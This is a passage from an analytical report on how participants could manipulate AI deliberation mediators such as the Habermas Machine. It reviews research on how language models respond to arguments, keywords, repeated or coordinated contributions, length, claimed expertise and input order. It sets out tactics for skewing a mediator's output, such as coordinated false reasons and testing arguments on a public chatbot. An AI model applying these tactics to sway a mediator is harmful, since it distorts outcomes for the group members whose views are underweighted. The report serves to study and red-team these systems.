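With sincere participants, the simulated election was the most important part of the system in ablation experiments, in which the team removed parts of the system and tested it with 1,692 people in 349 groups. In the system's predecessor, selecting among drafts mattered less than fine-tuning. Bakker and colleagues found that choosing the best of 16 drafts by predicted agreement did better than taking a single draft from the same model, with a coefficient of 0.12 in their regression on agreement ratings. Fine-tuning the generative model, instead of prompting it with a few examples,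 had a coefficient of 0.40.

An ablation can measure how much a system gains from predicting people's preferences, but it doesn't directly measure how easily one of those people could mislead the system. Still, if accurate predictions improve the statement a great deal, inaccurate ones could presumably make it much worse.

Maria states her position openly, so her false reason mainly affects her predicted ranking of the statements that share that position. A draft that objects to fines because they hurt the poor would probably move above one closer to what she really thinks.

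The effect of Maria's wording depends on how close the drafts' scores are. A small change of phrase could swap two drafts with almost equal scores, but even furious language may not reorder drafts whose scores are far apart. The 16 drafts all come from the same opinions, so many are likely to be similar. If so, her wording has the most influence on choices between similar drafts, and those choices matter least.

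She also cannot precisely control the ranking that the reward model predicts from her opinion. In a separate analysis, the team used a text encoder, a model that converts text into a list of numbers, to estimate each participant's position from the wording of the opinion. These estimates had a correlation of 0.64 with the positions that participants reported on a rating scale, so they accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation. The reward model is a different model and may do better, but this result suggests that even sincere people convey their positions imperfectly in a short paragraph, and that conveying a false second and third choice would be harder.

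Skilled writers may have an advantage. Tessler and colleagues warn that if the reward model misreads people who struggle to articulate their views, the result could favour the more articulate. Bakker and colleagues raise a similar concern about confident or authoritative writers, because people may treat the quality of a statement as a sign that they agree with it. Neither team measured how much influence such writers gain. If they gain any, a participant could exploit that by sounding more certain than she is.

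The reward model processes one participant at a time. Three people who coordinate what they write therefore produce three similar ballots, and the count gives each ballot full weight without checking whether the three reached their views independently.

### A false second choice under the Schulze method

This invented example shows how false reasons could change a simulated election. It uses a group of seven because the arithmetic is clearer than with the groups of up to five in the experiments. The group is discussing a shopping street, and the machine has drafted three statements. X would leave the street as it is, Y would add a cycle lane, and Z would close the street to cars.

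- Three shopkeepers rank them X, Y, Z.
- Two pedestrian campaigners rank them Z, Y, X.
- Two residents, who want the lane but need to reach their homes by car, rank them Y, X, Z.

The Schulze method first compares the statements in pairs. Y beats X by 4–3 and beats Z by 5–2. A statement that beats all the others always wins under this method, so Y becomes the group statement.

Now suppose the shopkeepers agree to write that a painted lane beside moving traffic would be the most dangerous option, and that if the council must change the street, it should remove all cars. They believe neither claim. If the reward model infers from this that they rank the statements X, Z, Y, then Z beats Y by 5–2. X still beats Z by 5–2 and Y still beats X by 4–3, so each statement now loses to one of the others.

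The Schulze method settles such a circle by comparing chains of victories, where each chain is as strong as its weakest victory. X beats Z with five votes and Z beats Y with five votes, so the chain from X to Y has a strength of 5. Y beats X with four votes, so X finishes ahead of Y. X also finishes ahead of Z, because its direct victory has a strength of 5, while the chain from Z through Y to X has a strength of 4. X, the shopkeepers' first choice, therefore wins because they lied about their second choice.

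| Ballots in the count | X against Y | X against Z | Y against Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is sincere | Y, 4–3 | X, 5–2 | Y, 5–2 | Y |
| All three shopkeepers appear to rank X, Z, Y | Y, 4–3 | X, 5–2 | Z, 5–2 | X |
| Only two shopkeepers do so | Y, 4–3 | X, 5–2 | Z, 4–3 | X and Y tie |
| All three do so, but the residents rank Y, Z, X | Y, 4–3 | Z, 4–3 | Z, 5–2 | Z |

The ploy works only if all three shopkeepers lie. If only two lie, the chains between X and Y are equally strong and the two statements tie. If only one lies, Y still beats both of its rivals and wins outright.

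The shopkeepers' plan can also give them their worst result. Suppose the two residents do not depend on their cars and would rather close the street than leave it alone, so they rank the statements Y, Z, X. Y still wins if everyone is sincere. But if the shopkeepers carry out their plan, Z beats both X and Y, and the group statement calls for closing the street. To avoid this, the shopkeepers would need to know how the residents rank X and Z.

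In a real session the shopkeepers would know even less than this example assumes, because X, Y and Z would not exist when they wrote. They would have to guess which compromises the machine was likely to draft, then find wording that lowered one of them on their predicted ballots without lowering their favourite. The published experiments do not test whether such wording would change the reward model's predictions as intended. The example shows only that, if it did, the counting rule would not stop the ploy.

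In some groups, nobody can gain by lying at this stage. If four of the seven sincerely ranked X first, X would win every comparison and its supporters would have no reason to lie. The other three could not stop X from winning by changing their predicted ballots, though their text might still affect the content of X.

### Adding up ratings instead of counting rankings

The predecessor system, in its main version, chose the candidate with the highest average predicted score. A small example shows how this rewards exaggeration.

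Suppose four people would rate statement A at 5 and statement B at 4, while a fifth would rate A at 3 and B at 6. A wins by 23 points to 22. If the fifth person reports 1 for A instead, A's total falls to 21 and B wins with 22. She needs no allies, and she can safely lower her rating for A without knowing how the others rated the statements, because a lower rating can never help A.

With rankings, the same group prefers A to B by 4–1. The fifth person already ranks B above A, so expressing more hostility to A can't lower its rank when there are only two options. The shopkeepers' ploy works under rankings because it changes the order of their preferences, which requires at least three options and more knowledge of the other participants.

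In the predecessor system, a reward model predicted these scores from each person's opinion, so participants did not enter them directly. To lower her predicted score for a statement, the fifth person would have had to write a sufficiently hostile opinion before the statement existed. It is unknown whether the model responded to heated language in this way.

The average was one of several rules that Bakker and colleagues considered. They drew on a family of formulas from welfare economics, in which u₁ to uₙ are the predicted scores of n people and α sets how much the rule favours those who are least satisfied:

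W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

When α is 0, the result is the ordinary average. When α is 1, the formula is undefined, so the family uses the nth root of the product of the scores instead. As α grows without limit, the result approaches the lowest score in the group. This standard is associated with the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging arrangements by how they treat the worst-off.

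Under this lowest-score rule, B wins the example even when everyone is sincere, because its lowest rating is 4 and A's is 3. But any one of the four people who prefer A could then reverse the result by reporting 2 for B. The rule is meant to protect the most dissatisfied participant, but it gives everyone a reason to appear dissatisfied. Bakker and colleagues found that participants' ratings of the resulting statements did not differ reliably between the rules. The choice of rule may therefore matter little when participants are sincere, but the example suggests that it could matter much more when they are strategic.

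### The participants' own vote

After the simulated elections, participants rank the surviving statements themselves, and the system also counts these ballots with the Schulze method. If the other participants find Maria's strategic reason about fines and the poor weak or irrelevant, they can rank the statement containing it last, whatever rankings the reward model predicted for them.

But they can only choose among the statements they receive. The simulated elections use different drafts but the same opinions, so a text that skews the reward model's output in one election will probably skew it the same way in the others. If the shopkeepers' ploy worked every time, the group might receive four versions of the statement that leaves the street alone and none that proposes a cycle lane, so the majority who would prefer a lane could not vote for one.

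The shopkeepers could also misreport their preferences on their real ballots, which is ordinary tactical voting and requires no false reasons. Ranking the statements X, Z, Y themselves has the same effect as leading the reward model to infer that order, and it is far more reliable because no model has to interpret their prose. By then they have also read the statements. But they still don't know how the others will vote, so they run the same risk of electing Z.

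### The critique

Participants write their critiques after reading several statements and learning which one won. They know much more than they did when they wrote their opinions, so this may be the best time to try to steer the machine. They can object to a particular sentence or ask for a particular addition. The reward model also uses each person's critique, together with her opinion, to predict her new ranking.

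Critiques change the result. Tessler and colleagues had 245 people in 50 groups write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. Groups preferred the statements from that version, even after the researchers allowed for differences in length.

To find out whose views the group statements reflected, the team used the text encoder again to turn each opinion and each group statement into a vector of 768 numbers. They drew a line between the vectors for a sentence agreeing with the proposal and a sentence disagreeing with it, and measured where every text fell along that line. Group statements fell within the range of their members' opinions 96 per cent of the time. The team then modelled each group statement's position on the line as a weighted average of the members' positions, and added up the weights of the members in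 the minority.

On average, the minority made up 29 per cent of a group. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, in proportion to its size, and 0.36 in the revised statements. If everyone in the majority sat at 1 on the line and everyone in the minority at 0, the initial statement would sit at 0.71 and the revised one at 0.64. The shift is modest, but someone negotiating over the wording of a statement might still want it.

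The designers suggest that the initial statement appeals to the majority, which prompts critiques from the minority, and that the revision then moves towards the minority's position. This may reward people who pose as dissenters, though that is an inference, not a finding. If people who complain get extra weight, a participant who is fairly content with the first statement could gain by writing as though it had left out her views.

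The pose might not work. The researchers identified the minority from ratings that participants gave before the session, and they calculated the weights from the original opinions, not the critiques. The machine could therefore be responding to disagreement already visible in the opinions, and a majority member who complained might get no extra weight. Even if the pose worked, it would suit someone who really dissents and overstates how far she is from the group. Someone who supports the cycle lane and pretends to oppose it would pull the statement away from what she wants. The published experiments did not include a direct test, which would ask some contented participants to write aggrieved critiques and measure how far the revision moved.

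The average also conceals variation between groups. Chooi and colleagues note that the influence of minorities is an empirical result that holds only on average, while the Schulze method itself readily overrides a minority in favor of a slight majority. In simulations with preferences generated by ChatGPT, they found that the method could choose statements that a sizeable group of voters had good grounds to block. Minorities that can't count on fair treatment in their own session have a stronger motive to exaggerate, even if minorities do well on average.

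This analysis would not detect Maria's kind of misstatement. The line runs from disagreement to agreement, so it captures a text's position but little of its reasoning. Two statements opposing compulsory voting could fall at nearly the same place even if their reasons differ, such as sparing the poor and keeping uninterested people away from the polls. The weights might therefore look fair even if every reason in the statement were false.

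Participants finish by choosing between the revised winning statement and the original winner, which limits what any critique can achieve. If an insincere critique makes the statement worse for most of the group, they can choose the original. Participants preferred the revised statement in 64 to 68 per cent of cases, depending on the cohort.

### The assumption of sincerity

Tessler and colleagues, who designed the Habermas Machine, wrote in 2024 that one weakness of ordinary deliberation is that some people adopt extreme views to gain influence. They also said that fair AI-assisted debate would require participants who are prepared to contribute in good faith.

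Tessler and colleagues are more explicit in their 2026 paper, where they write that the machine "assumes that individuals sincerely input their preferences", and that strategic misrepresentation could produce statements that miss the group's true common ground. They note that strategic voting sometimes encourages people to build coalitions, so its effects need not all be bad, but they consider the system too complex to predict those effects easily. They also warn that participants might learn to manipulate the machine through repeated use, even without understanding how it works.

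People had little opportunity to learn this way in the experiments. Most participants discussed three questions in about an hour, and members of the virtual citizens' assembly discussed nine over three weekly sessions. The designers suggest neighbourhood associations and university governing bodies as possible users, and these groups might use a mediator with the same people for years.

Tessler and colleagues therefore call for more research and for red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses before others exploit them. They want to know what a rational strategic participant would do and how likely people are to try it. Researchers could start without recruiting anyone, because the team has published its questions and the human feedback it used for training. Researchers could train a similar reward model on these data, give it sincere and strategic versions of the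 same opinion, and count how often the predicted winner changes, though a well-funded participant could use the same data to practise gaming the system.

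## Experiments on which arguments language models give weight to

Until someone runs that experiment on a mediator, the closest evidence comes from tests of language models on other tasks. Researchers have given models conflicting arguments, web pages or other models' answers, varied one feature at a time and recorded how the output changed. In most of this work the model had to pick a side or an answer, whereas a mediator has to write a text that a divided group will accept. A feature that reverses a forced choice might change only a clause in a group statement, so the experiments are better evidence of which features matter than of how much they would matter in mediation.

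### How far arguments move a model

A strategic reason can work only if reasons in the input change what the model writes. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) tested this on 107 contested questions from ProCon, an Encyclopaedia Britannica website that collects arguments on American debates. The questions range from gun control to whether golf is a sport and come with 517 arguments in favour and 498 against.

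Each model had to choose between two positions. It saw no arguments, arguments for one side only, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both sides. The researchers worded the questions neutrally, because models tend to agree with any opinion that a question implies, and they shuffled the arguments. Five models answered all 107 questions, each model receiving 105,930 prompts: Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Opus 4, and the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini answered only the ten questions on which those five disagreed most.

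On average, every model's answers shifted towards the arguments it received. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers on whether to take down historic statues are typical:

| Arguments in the input | Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers |
|---|---|
| None | Evenly split |
| Only for taking statues down | 100% in favour |
| Three for, one against | 93.3% in favour |
| One for, three against | 59.4% against |
| Only against | 97.2% against |

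A single contrary argument sometimes had a very large effect. When Llama 3.1 405B received only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, it opposed the law every time. When it received one argument for the law and three against, it opposed the law only 6.7 per cent of the time. For eight of the nine models, a single argument shifted answers by more than 50 per cent on at least one question.

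This does not mean that a lone dissenter will usually prevail. The model may already have leaned towards the law, so that one favourable argument was enough to restore its usual answer. Strong leanings were common; in 38.6 per cent of the combinations of model and question, the model gave the same answer at least 95 per cent of the time before it saw any argument. If a mediator behaves similarly, a participant whose reason matches the model's leaning could get more than her share of influence, even without being dishonest.

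Triedman and Shmatikov scored each model from 0 to 100 by adding up the shifts in its answers, but only where its most common answer changed sides. A model whose support for a proposal fell from 95 to 55 per cent would score zero, so a model can score low even if its answers shifted a lot. On the ten most disputed questions, scores ranged from 5.67 for Grok 3 mini to 10.58 for Grok 3. Arguments occasionally backfired. For example, one-sided arguments against banning TikTok shifted Llama 3.1 8B's answers 12.2 per cent towards a ban.

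Arguments that worked on one model tended to work on others. The typical correlation was 0.72 between models of the same family and 0.51 between models of different families, although results for Gemini 2.0 Flash barely correlated with the rest. A participant who knew which company's model a mediator used could therefore test arguments on that company's public chatbot to get some idea of which would work on the mediator.

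All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may respond differently. The forced choice also exaggerates the effect of a single argument. A model that must answer A or B can only keep its answer or switch, while a mediator can add a sentence about the dissenting argument and leave the rest of the statement unchanged.

### Relevance and keywords

The best support for keyword targeting comes from an early experiment on web search in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024). The researchers collected yes-or-no questions with conflicting answers online, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one real web paragraph for each side and recorded which side its answer took. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it. The models were LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna,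 WizardLM, GPT-4 and Claude Instant, which developers have long since replaced.

The researchers then edited the paragraphs that argued for "yes" and compared each edit with a control edit that only added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding keywords raised the win rate, and so did opening the paragraph with a sentence saying that it was about the question. Changes that make a text more credible to people, such as adding scientific references or using a more objective tone, had little effect on the win rate or lowered it. Triedman and Shmatikov object that the questions were not neutrally worded, which may have pushed the answers one way and distorted the win rates. This does not obviously explain why keywords helped and references didn't.

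The edits made a paragraph more relevant to the question, so this finding supports echoing the organiser's own words. It does not show that a model gives extra weight to morally charged terms, so it gives less support to tactics such as a shopkeeper calling three lost parking spaces an "accessibility" issue. Participants in a consultation also have less to gain from making their answers more relevant. Web paragraphs vary in how closely they address a question, while participants have all just read the same one, so most of their answers will already be relevant.

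The same idea has led to a small industry called generative engine optimization, which words web pages so that AI search engines cite them more. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reviews 45 studies of the practice, beginning with the one by Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues that named it. Aggarwal's team gave GPT-3.5-turbo the top five Google results for a query, rewrote one of them, and measured that page's share of the answer, giving more credit for text near the beginning. An unedited page had a share of 19.3 per cent. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2 per cent and adding statistics raised it to 25.2, but stuffing the page with keywords lowered it to 17.7.

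Keywords helped in one experiment and hurt in the other. The experiments measured different outcomes, since a model can adopt a page's conclusion without giving the page much space. A mediator's participants might want either outcome. Someone opposed to a cycle lane wants the statement to oppose it, while someone with an unusual concern may be content with a sentence that mentions it.

Later work found weaker effects. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested rewriting methods from the original study, such as adding statistics or a more authoritative tone, on more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents in six domains. One domain consisted of controversial questions with text snippets on both sides, which is fairly close to what a consultation collects. Most methods did little to make a model cite a document earlier. Martinez counts positive results in only 3 of the benchmark's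 54 combinations of method and domain, with none in question answering. Puerto and colleagues also found that the gains shrank as more documents used the same method. If that holds for mediators, a keyword trick would lose its value once most participants knew it.

Tailored rewriting may work better than general tips. In *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had leading models explain which retrieved pages they favoured, turned the explanations into rules, and rewrote pages to fit them. The models' answers then used the rewritten pages more, and the rules differed between subject areas. A lobbying firm would have the means to do this, though a participant in a one-off consultation rarely would.

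Asking a model what convinces it is a poor substitute for testing it. Wan and colleagues found little relation between how convincing a model rated a paragraph in isolation and how often that paragraph won against others.

None of these studies tested keyword targeting on a deliberation mediator. The search experiments leave a real possibility that wording matters, but they don't identify words a participant could rely on. The risk is probably greatest in very large consultations, if software selects the most relevant contributions before a model summarises them, because contributions that aren't selected can't influence the summary.

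### The number of similar voices

Coordinated framing depends on a model giving more weight to a claim because several people make it. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) examined this with six models. Five answered a question and gave short reasons, and the sixth, the decider, read the question and their responses before giving a final answer. The researchers told some of the five to argue for a particular wrong answer, inventing evidence if necessary, so those models gave reasons purely for effect, as strategic participants do.

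The questions covered social stereotypes, difficult academic subjects and the choice of software tools. One experiment varied how many of five models gave the decider a wrong answer. All six were copies of the same model, and the models tested included Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most deciders remained fairly accurate when one or two of the others were wrong, but accuracy fell sharply at three, when the wrong side became the majority. Gemma 3 12B got fewer than one question in ten right when all five opposed it. OpenAI's o4-mini, the newest decider in the study, works through a problem before answering and showed the same sharp drop at three.

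These questions had correct answers, so following the majority was an error. A mediator, by contrast, is supposed to reflect how many people hold a view. This sensitivity to numbers becomes a weakness when participants do not write independently, as with the five shopkeepers who agreed to write about ambulances.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, came closer to that problem by separating the number of sources from the number of copies. They gave 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, two tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables differed in one fact, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions. The models came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and had between 3 and 72 billion parameters. The researchers measured the effect of naming a source as a change in probability:

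preference for A's source = P(answer A, sources named) − P(answer A, no sources named)

When each side had one table, the models gave more weight to government sources than to newspapers, and more to newspapers than to private individuals or social media users. The researchers then set one government table against tables from two social media users who agreed with each other, or against one user's table shown twice.

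| Set against one government table | Average change in preference (percentage points) | Version the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 | Social media |
| One table naming both users | 6.2 | Government |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 | Social media |

Repeating the table had a much larger effect than adding a second person. If the same is true of mediators, five shopkeepers would gain more by sending five separate letters than one letter with five signatures, even though the evidence is the same. Instructing the models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect, but in most cases did not restore their original preference for government sources.

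This experiment did not test paraphrases, which the shopkeepers would presumably send instead of identical letters. But in the work of Ko and colleagues, the voices supporting a wrong answer gave differently worded reasons for it, and they still prevailed when they were in the majority. Together, the two studies make it plausible that a single prompted model would count coordinated contributions as separate support, as the Habermas Machine's simulated election does by design.

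These results seem to conflict with the case of the Affordable Care Act, where one argument overcame three others. However, the model had probably read a great deal about that law in training, whereas no model's training data includes the birthday of an invented person. Repetition may matter most when a model has no other information. This is the situation in many local consultations, where a model is unlikely to know, for example, whether ambulances already get stuck on a particular shopping street.

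### Views that few people share

If language models give more weight to views that more people hold, they should underrepresent unusual ones. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examined this in a task much closer to an AI mediator's real job than any of those above. Researchers asked 300 Americans about each of ten subjects, including tariffs, tipping, refugees and compulsory vaccination, and language models summarised the resulting 3,000 written opinions for policymakers.

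To judge the summaries, the researchers recruited another 4,500 people. Each wrote an opinion and rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented her view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether she would approve of policymakers using it. She also compared it with a second summary. The team used these 4,500 judgements to train and test a small model that predicts how a person with a given opinion would rate a summary. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's judgements, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model.

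The team then used this judge to score 18 summarizers, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek-V3.1 and several sizes of Qwen3. On a scale from 0 to 1, overall scores ranged only from 0.550 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.622 for GPT-5 Mini. Summaries improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, then stopped improving.

The researchers identified minority opinions in two ways. One was automatic. They used a text encoder to place opinions with similar meanings near one another, then compared how crowded each opinion's surroundings were with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings were:

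outlier score of an opinion = average density around its neighbours ÷ density around the opinion itself

A score well above 1 means that few people wrote anything similar. On the tariff question, the team calculated scores separately for people who expected good effects, people who expected bad effects and people who were neutral, so the method picked out unusual reasons among people who agreed on the conclusion. For example, one respondent favoured tariffs because they restart conversations about race. The difference between that reason and more common ones is close to the difference between Maria's real reason and her stated one.

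Across all ten subjects, summaries represented these unusual opinions less well than the rest, by an average of 0.036, compared with a gap of 0.001 between randomly chosen groups. All 18 models showed the bias, with gaps between 0.031 and 0.040. The effect is modest, since 0.036 is about 0.3 of a point out of 5 on the scale that people used.

The researchers also surveyed 1,000 new people about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI had changed their lives, and asked them whether their opinion differed from most Americans'. Those who said yes were less well represented too, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The overlap between this group and the people the automatic method found was below 10 per cent.

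The finding is limited because the scores came from the trained judge. A model trained mostly on ordinary opinions may underrate how well a summary covers an unusual one, and the comparison with random groups cannot rule that out. It is also reasonable for a summary of 1,000 opinions to omit some, such as that of a respondent who used AI to help brew kombucha. But a rare objection to a policy can still be important, and a summary that omits it gives policymakers no chance to consider it.

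The experiment's result could give participants a motive to choose their stated reasons strategically, although the experiment did not test whether they do. Someone with an unusual objection might expect the summary to leave it out and give a common one instead. This would add weight to her side but make her real objection look even rarer than it is, so anyone else who holds it would find it harder to get it into the summary.

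### Length

People who talk more in meetings tend to have more influence, and Ko and colleagues tested whether the same is true with models. They kept one wrong voice among the five and lengthened its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs. Accuracy fell on most tasks, even though a single short dissent had lowered most models' accuracy only slightly.

The team reports this experiment for two deciders, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B. On the stereotype questions, the 7B model lost about three to four percentage points. The 14B model was hardly affected when the question left the answer open, but lost about ten points when the text contained the answer. In one such case, it repeated the wording of a five-sentence argument that there was too little information, although the other voices had each correctly pointed to the answer in one sentence.

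Three paragraphs usually contain more points than one sentence, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of extra content. Either way, a longer text would be worth writing for a participant. Habermas Machine participants could write at most 200 words, but many public consultations accept submissions of any length. Without a limit, an organisation with paid staff could exploit this tendency far more easily than a resident with ten minutes to spare. None of these studies varied the length of one contribution to a mediator and measured its share of the group statement.

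### Claimed expertise and style

A participant can claim authority by giving herself a title or by writing like someone who knows the subject. Schuster and colleagues found that adding an academic title to a person's name had only a weak effect, while attributing a claim to a government body or a popular newspaper had a larger one. However, the sources appeared as labels above tables, so the result may not apply to a contribution that begins "as a doctor".

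Ko and colleagues tested claims of that kind more directly. They told three wrong voices to stress their experience and reliability, argue with logic and evidence, or appeal to emotion, and compared each group with three wrong voices using a neutral style. None of these styles made the wrong voices more persuasive to Qwen2.5 7B, and some made them slightly less so. With the larger Qwen2.5 14B, the first two styles lowered accuracy in every group of academic subjects. On stereotype questions with no clear answer, all three styles lowered accuracy, by up to seven points. When the text contained the answer, they had no effect.

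The researchers suggest that more capable models may be more sensitive to rhetoric. Results from two sizes of one model are weak evidence for a trend, and Wan and colleagues had found that a credible-sounding style hardly helped with several older models, including GPT-4. Still, a mediator usually works on questions of value that have no clear answer, and such questions resemble the conditions under which style had the most effect.

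Ko and colleagues studied expertise that shows in the quality of the writing by having more capable models write the wrong arguments. Qwen2.5 14B misled the decider more than Qwen2.5 7B did, and GPT-4o more than GPT-4o mini. But in several tasks Qwen2.5 14B was also better than GPT-4o at misleading other Qwen models. The team attributes this to deciders giving more weight to text that resembles their own output. If that is right, people who write their contributions with a chatbot from the company whose model runs the mediator could gain influence without intending to. The Habermas Machine's designers worried that skilled human writers might also gain influence, but this experiment used only models, so it doesn't show whether they do.

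### Place in the input

A text's position among the others had some of the largest effects in the search experiments. Puerto and colleagues found that moving a document up the list given to the model improved its citation rank more than any rewriting method did. Part of this effect may come from their measure, which records how early the model cites a document, since a model that works through its input in order will cite the first item first. Position also affects how much rewriting helps. Martinez reports that in the original study of generative engine optimization, adding references to a page increased its share of the answer by 115 per cent if the page started in fifth place and reduced it by 30 per cent if it started in first.

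The direction of the order effect is less certain. Triedman and Shmatikov cite earlier work in which larger models favoured evidence that came later. Most researchers now control for order, and the experiments on repetition, numbers and contested questions all either shuffled their inputs or ran them in more than one order.

In the deliberation task itself, the order of opinions made no clear difference. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* gave GPT-5 Mini and Qwen3-30B lists of 500 and 1,000 opinions and measured how well the summaries represented the opinion at each position. The scores varied without a consistent trend. The paper's introduction lists order bias among the problems it identified, but the detailed test does not support that claim for these two models.

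The organiser's software arranges the texts, so few participants could exploit an order effect. They could try only if the software kept contributions in the order they arrived. A group that knew this could submit first or last, but the organiser could remove the advantage by shuffling the contributions.

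## How people behave in group experiments and public consultations

The language models that argued for wrong answers did so because researchers told them to. People decide for themselves whether to mislead a group, and many may never consider it or may not see how it would help them. Laboratory experiments on voting and debate offer some evidence of what people do when they would benefit from misleading others. Public consultations show what organised groups submit when they care about a decision, but usually not what the senders believed.

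### Honesty before a vote

In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011), Goeree and Yariv tested whether discussion helps groups whose members want different things. Each member had private evidence about which of two options was correct and did not know the other members' preferences. They varied how far the members' interests conflicted and whether a decision required a simple majority, a two-thirds majority or unanimity. Some groups voted without talking, while others first exchanged messages in their own words.

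The voting rule strongly affected the outcome when members could not talk to each other, roughly as theory predicts. Discussion made outcomes much more similar across the rules and improved decisions under all of them. Members consistently revealed their private evidence, mostly in messages to the whole group. Austen-Smith and Feddersen's theory suggests that members would lie much more when a decision must be unanimous, because a member who misleads the others can still veto the result.

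This finding is the best reason to doubt that participants will game a mediator whenever they theoretically could. It is stronger evidence than a survey about honesty would be, because the researchers knew what information each person had and could compare it with what she told the group. But these participants were reporting a fact that the experimenter had given them, whereas people writing to a mediator report their own reasons and can change the emphasis without saying anything they would consider a lie.

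Minozzi and Woon (2018), in *Direct Response and the Strategy Method in an Experimental Cheap Talk Game*, note that senders in laboratory tests of cheap talk usually reveal more than equilibrium theory predicts. They suggest that this is because people don't fully think through what would happen if they sent a different message. To test this, they compared ordinary play, in which a sender reacts to the situation she faces, with a procedure that makes her plan a message for every possible situation.

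If that explanation is right, some of the honesty in these experiments comes from limited foresight and may not last once people gain experience or ask a chatbot to think for them. In some laboratory games with repeated rounds of discussion and voting, players became less truthful and less trusting over time.

### Arguments that speakers keep to themselves

People can also steer a group by staying silent. In *Cognition and Strategy* (Dickson, Hafer and Landa, 2007), participants with different interests and information chose whether to speak or listen before voting on a common outcome. They chose in ways that served their goals, but some understood the situation better than others. In particular, they differed in how well they grasped that silence was sometimes as informative as an argument. If people differ as much in their understanding of a mediator, gaming it would shift influence towards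 those who understand it best, even if most participants tried.

The same researchers' next study examined when a speaker does better by withholding a sincere argument. In the Dickson, Hafer and Landa (2008) model in *Rules of Debate*, two speakers address listeners who do not yet know which side suits them. A listener who finds an argument convincing learns that the speaker's side is right for her. A listener who doesn't may learn the opposite, and q is the probability that she learns this directly from the unconvincing argument.

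In a simplified case, a listener will choose a number from 0 to 1, and a speaker wants that number to be 1. The choice that suits the listener is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the listener doesn't know which of the two the speaker wants. The speaker's loss is the square of the distance between the listener's choice and 1.

If the speaker stays silent, the listener chooses 0.5 and the speaker loses 0.25. If he makes his argument, there is a 50 per cent chance that it convinces her, and he then loses nothing. If it fails, she chooses 0 with probability q, which costs him 1, and otherwise stays at 0.5. His expected loss is therefore

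½ × [q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.25] = 0.125 + 0.375q.

This is below 0.25 only if q is less than one-third. If q is higher, the speaker does better to say nothing, even though his argument is sincere and has an even chance of convincing her.

Dickson and colleagues modeled debate rules that varied in whether speakers heard each other first and in how the debate ended. In the full model, a high q discourages argument under all of these rules. When q is low, some rules lead speakers to reveal as much as they can, and others as little as they can. In a laboratory comparison of four combinations of rules and information, participants behaved broadly as the model predicted.

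This describes half of what Maria did, which was to withhold her real argument about uninterested voters. She then gave an argument she did not believe. Speakers in the main model cannot do that, because they can only make their own argument or say something empty. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people suppress unpopular reasons, but gives no direct evidence that they invent better ones.

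### Dividing $7,200 among charities

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked 879 participants, in groups of three, to help divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. In most rounds, a language model joined the group's live chat as a facilitator. It summarised people's views and tried to bring them together, but it was not strictly an AI mediator because it did not write a group statement.

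Each group completed three rounds, with three different charities in each. Members first privately divided a budget among the charities, then chatted for five minutes, then divided it again. The average of their final divisions became the group's decision.

The first study, with 204 people, compared facilitators based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. The second, with 675 people, compared two Gemini facilitators with no facilitator. One mainly summarised the discussion, while the other checked for a list of problems, such as quick agreement that nobody had justified, and asked questions to address them.

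| Second study | Average rise in agreement (score from 0 to 100) | Messages from participants per discussion | "I felt heard" (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | 7.1 | 15.0 | 4.5 |
| Summarising facilitator | 8.5 | 14.0 | 4.4 |
| Questioning facilitator | 7.1 | 14.0 | 4.4 |

Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, which had little room to rise because the typical group without a facilitator ended in complete agreement. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but having one did not make them contribute more equally.

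The facilitators did affect where the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Parisi and colleagues did not design the study to test for such shifts and treat the result as exploratory. Based on the transcripts, they suggest that the facilitators often repeated unusual proposals, which made them seem more legitimate or gave the group a number to start from.

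One discussion shows how this could happen. A participant suggested giving two animal charities 40 per cent each and an orphans' charity 20 per cent. Another had split everything evenly between the animal charities but was willing to change. The facilitator pointed out that the even split would leave the orphans with nothing, and the first participant offered to accept it. The facilitator then proposed the even split to the group, and all three agreed.

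Nobody in that chat appears to have been trying to manipulate the result. But a participant who wanted a lopsided result could exploit the same habit by opening with an extreme figure and letting the facilitator repeat it. This would be weight exploitation, and the participant would not need to give a false reason. The study did not test whether this tactic works.

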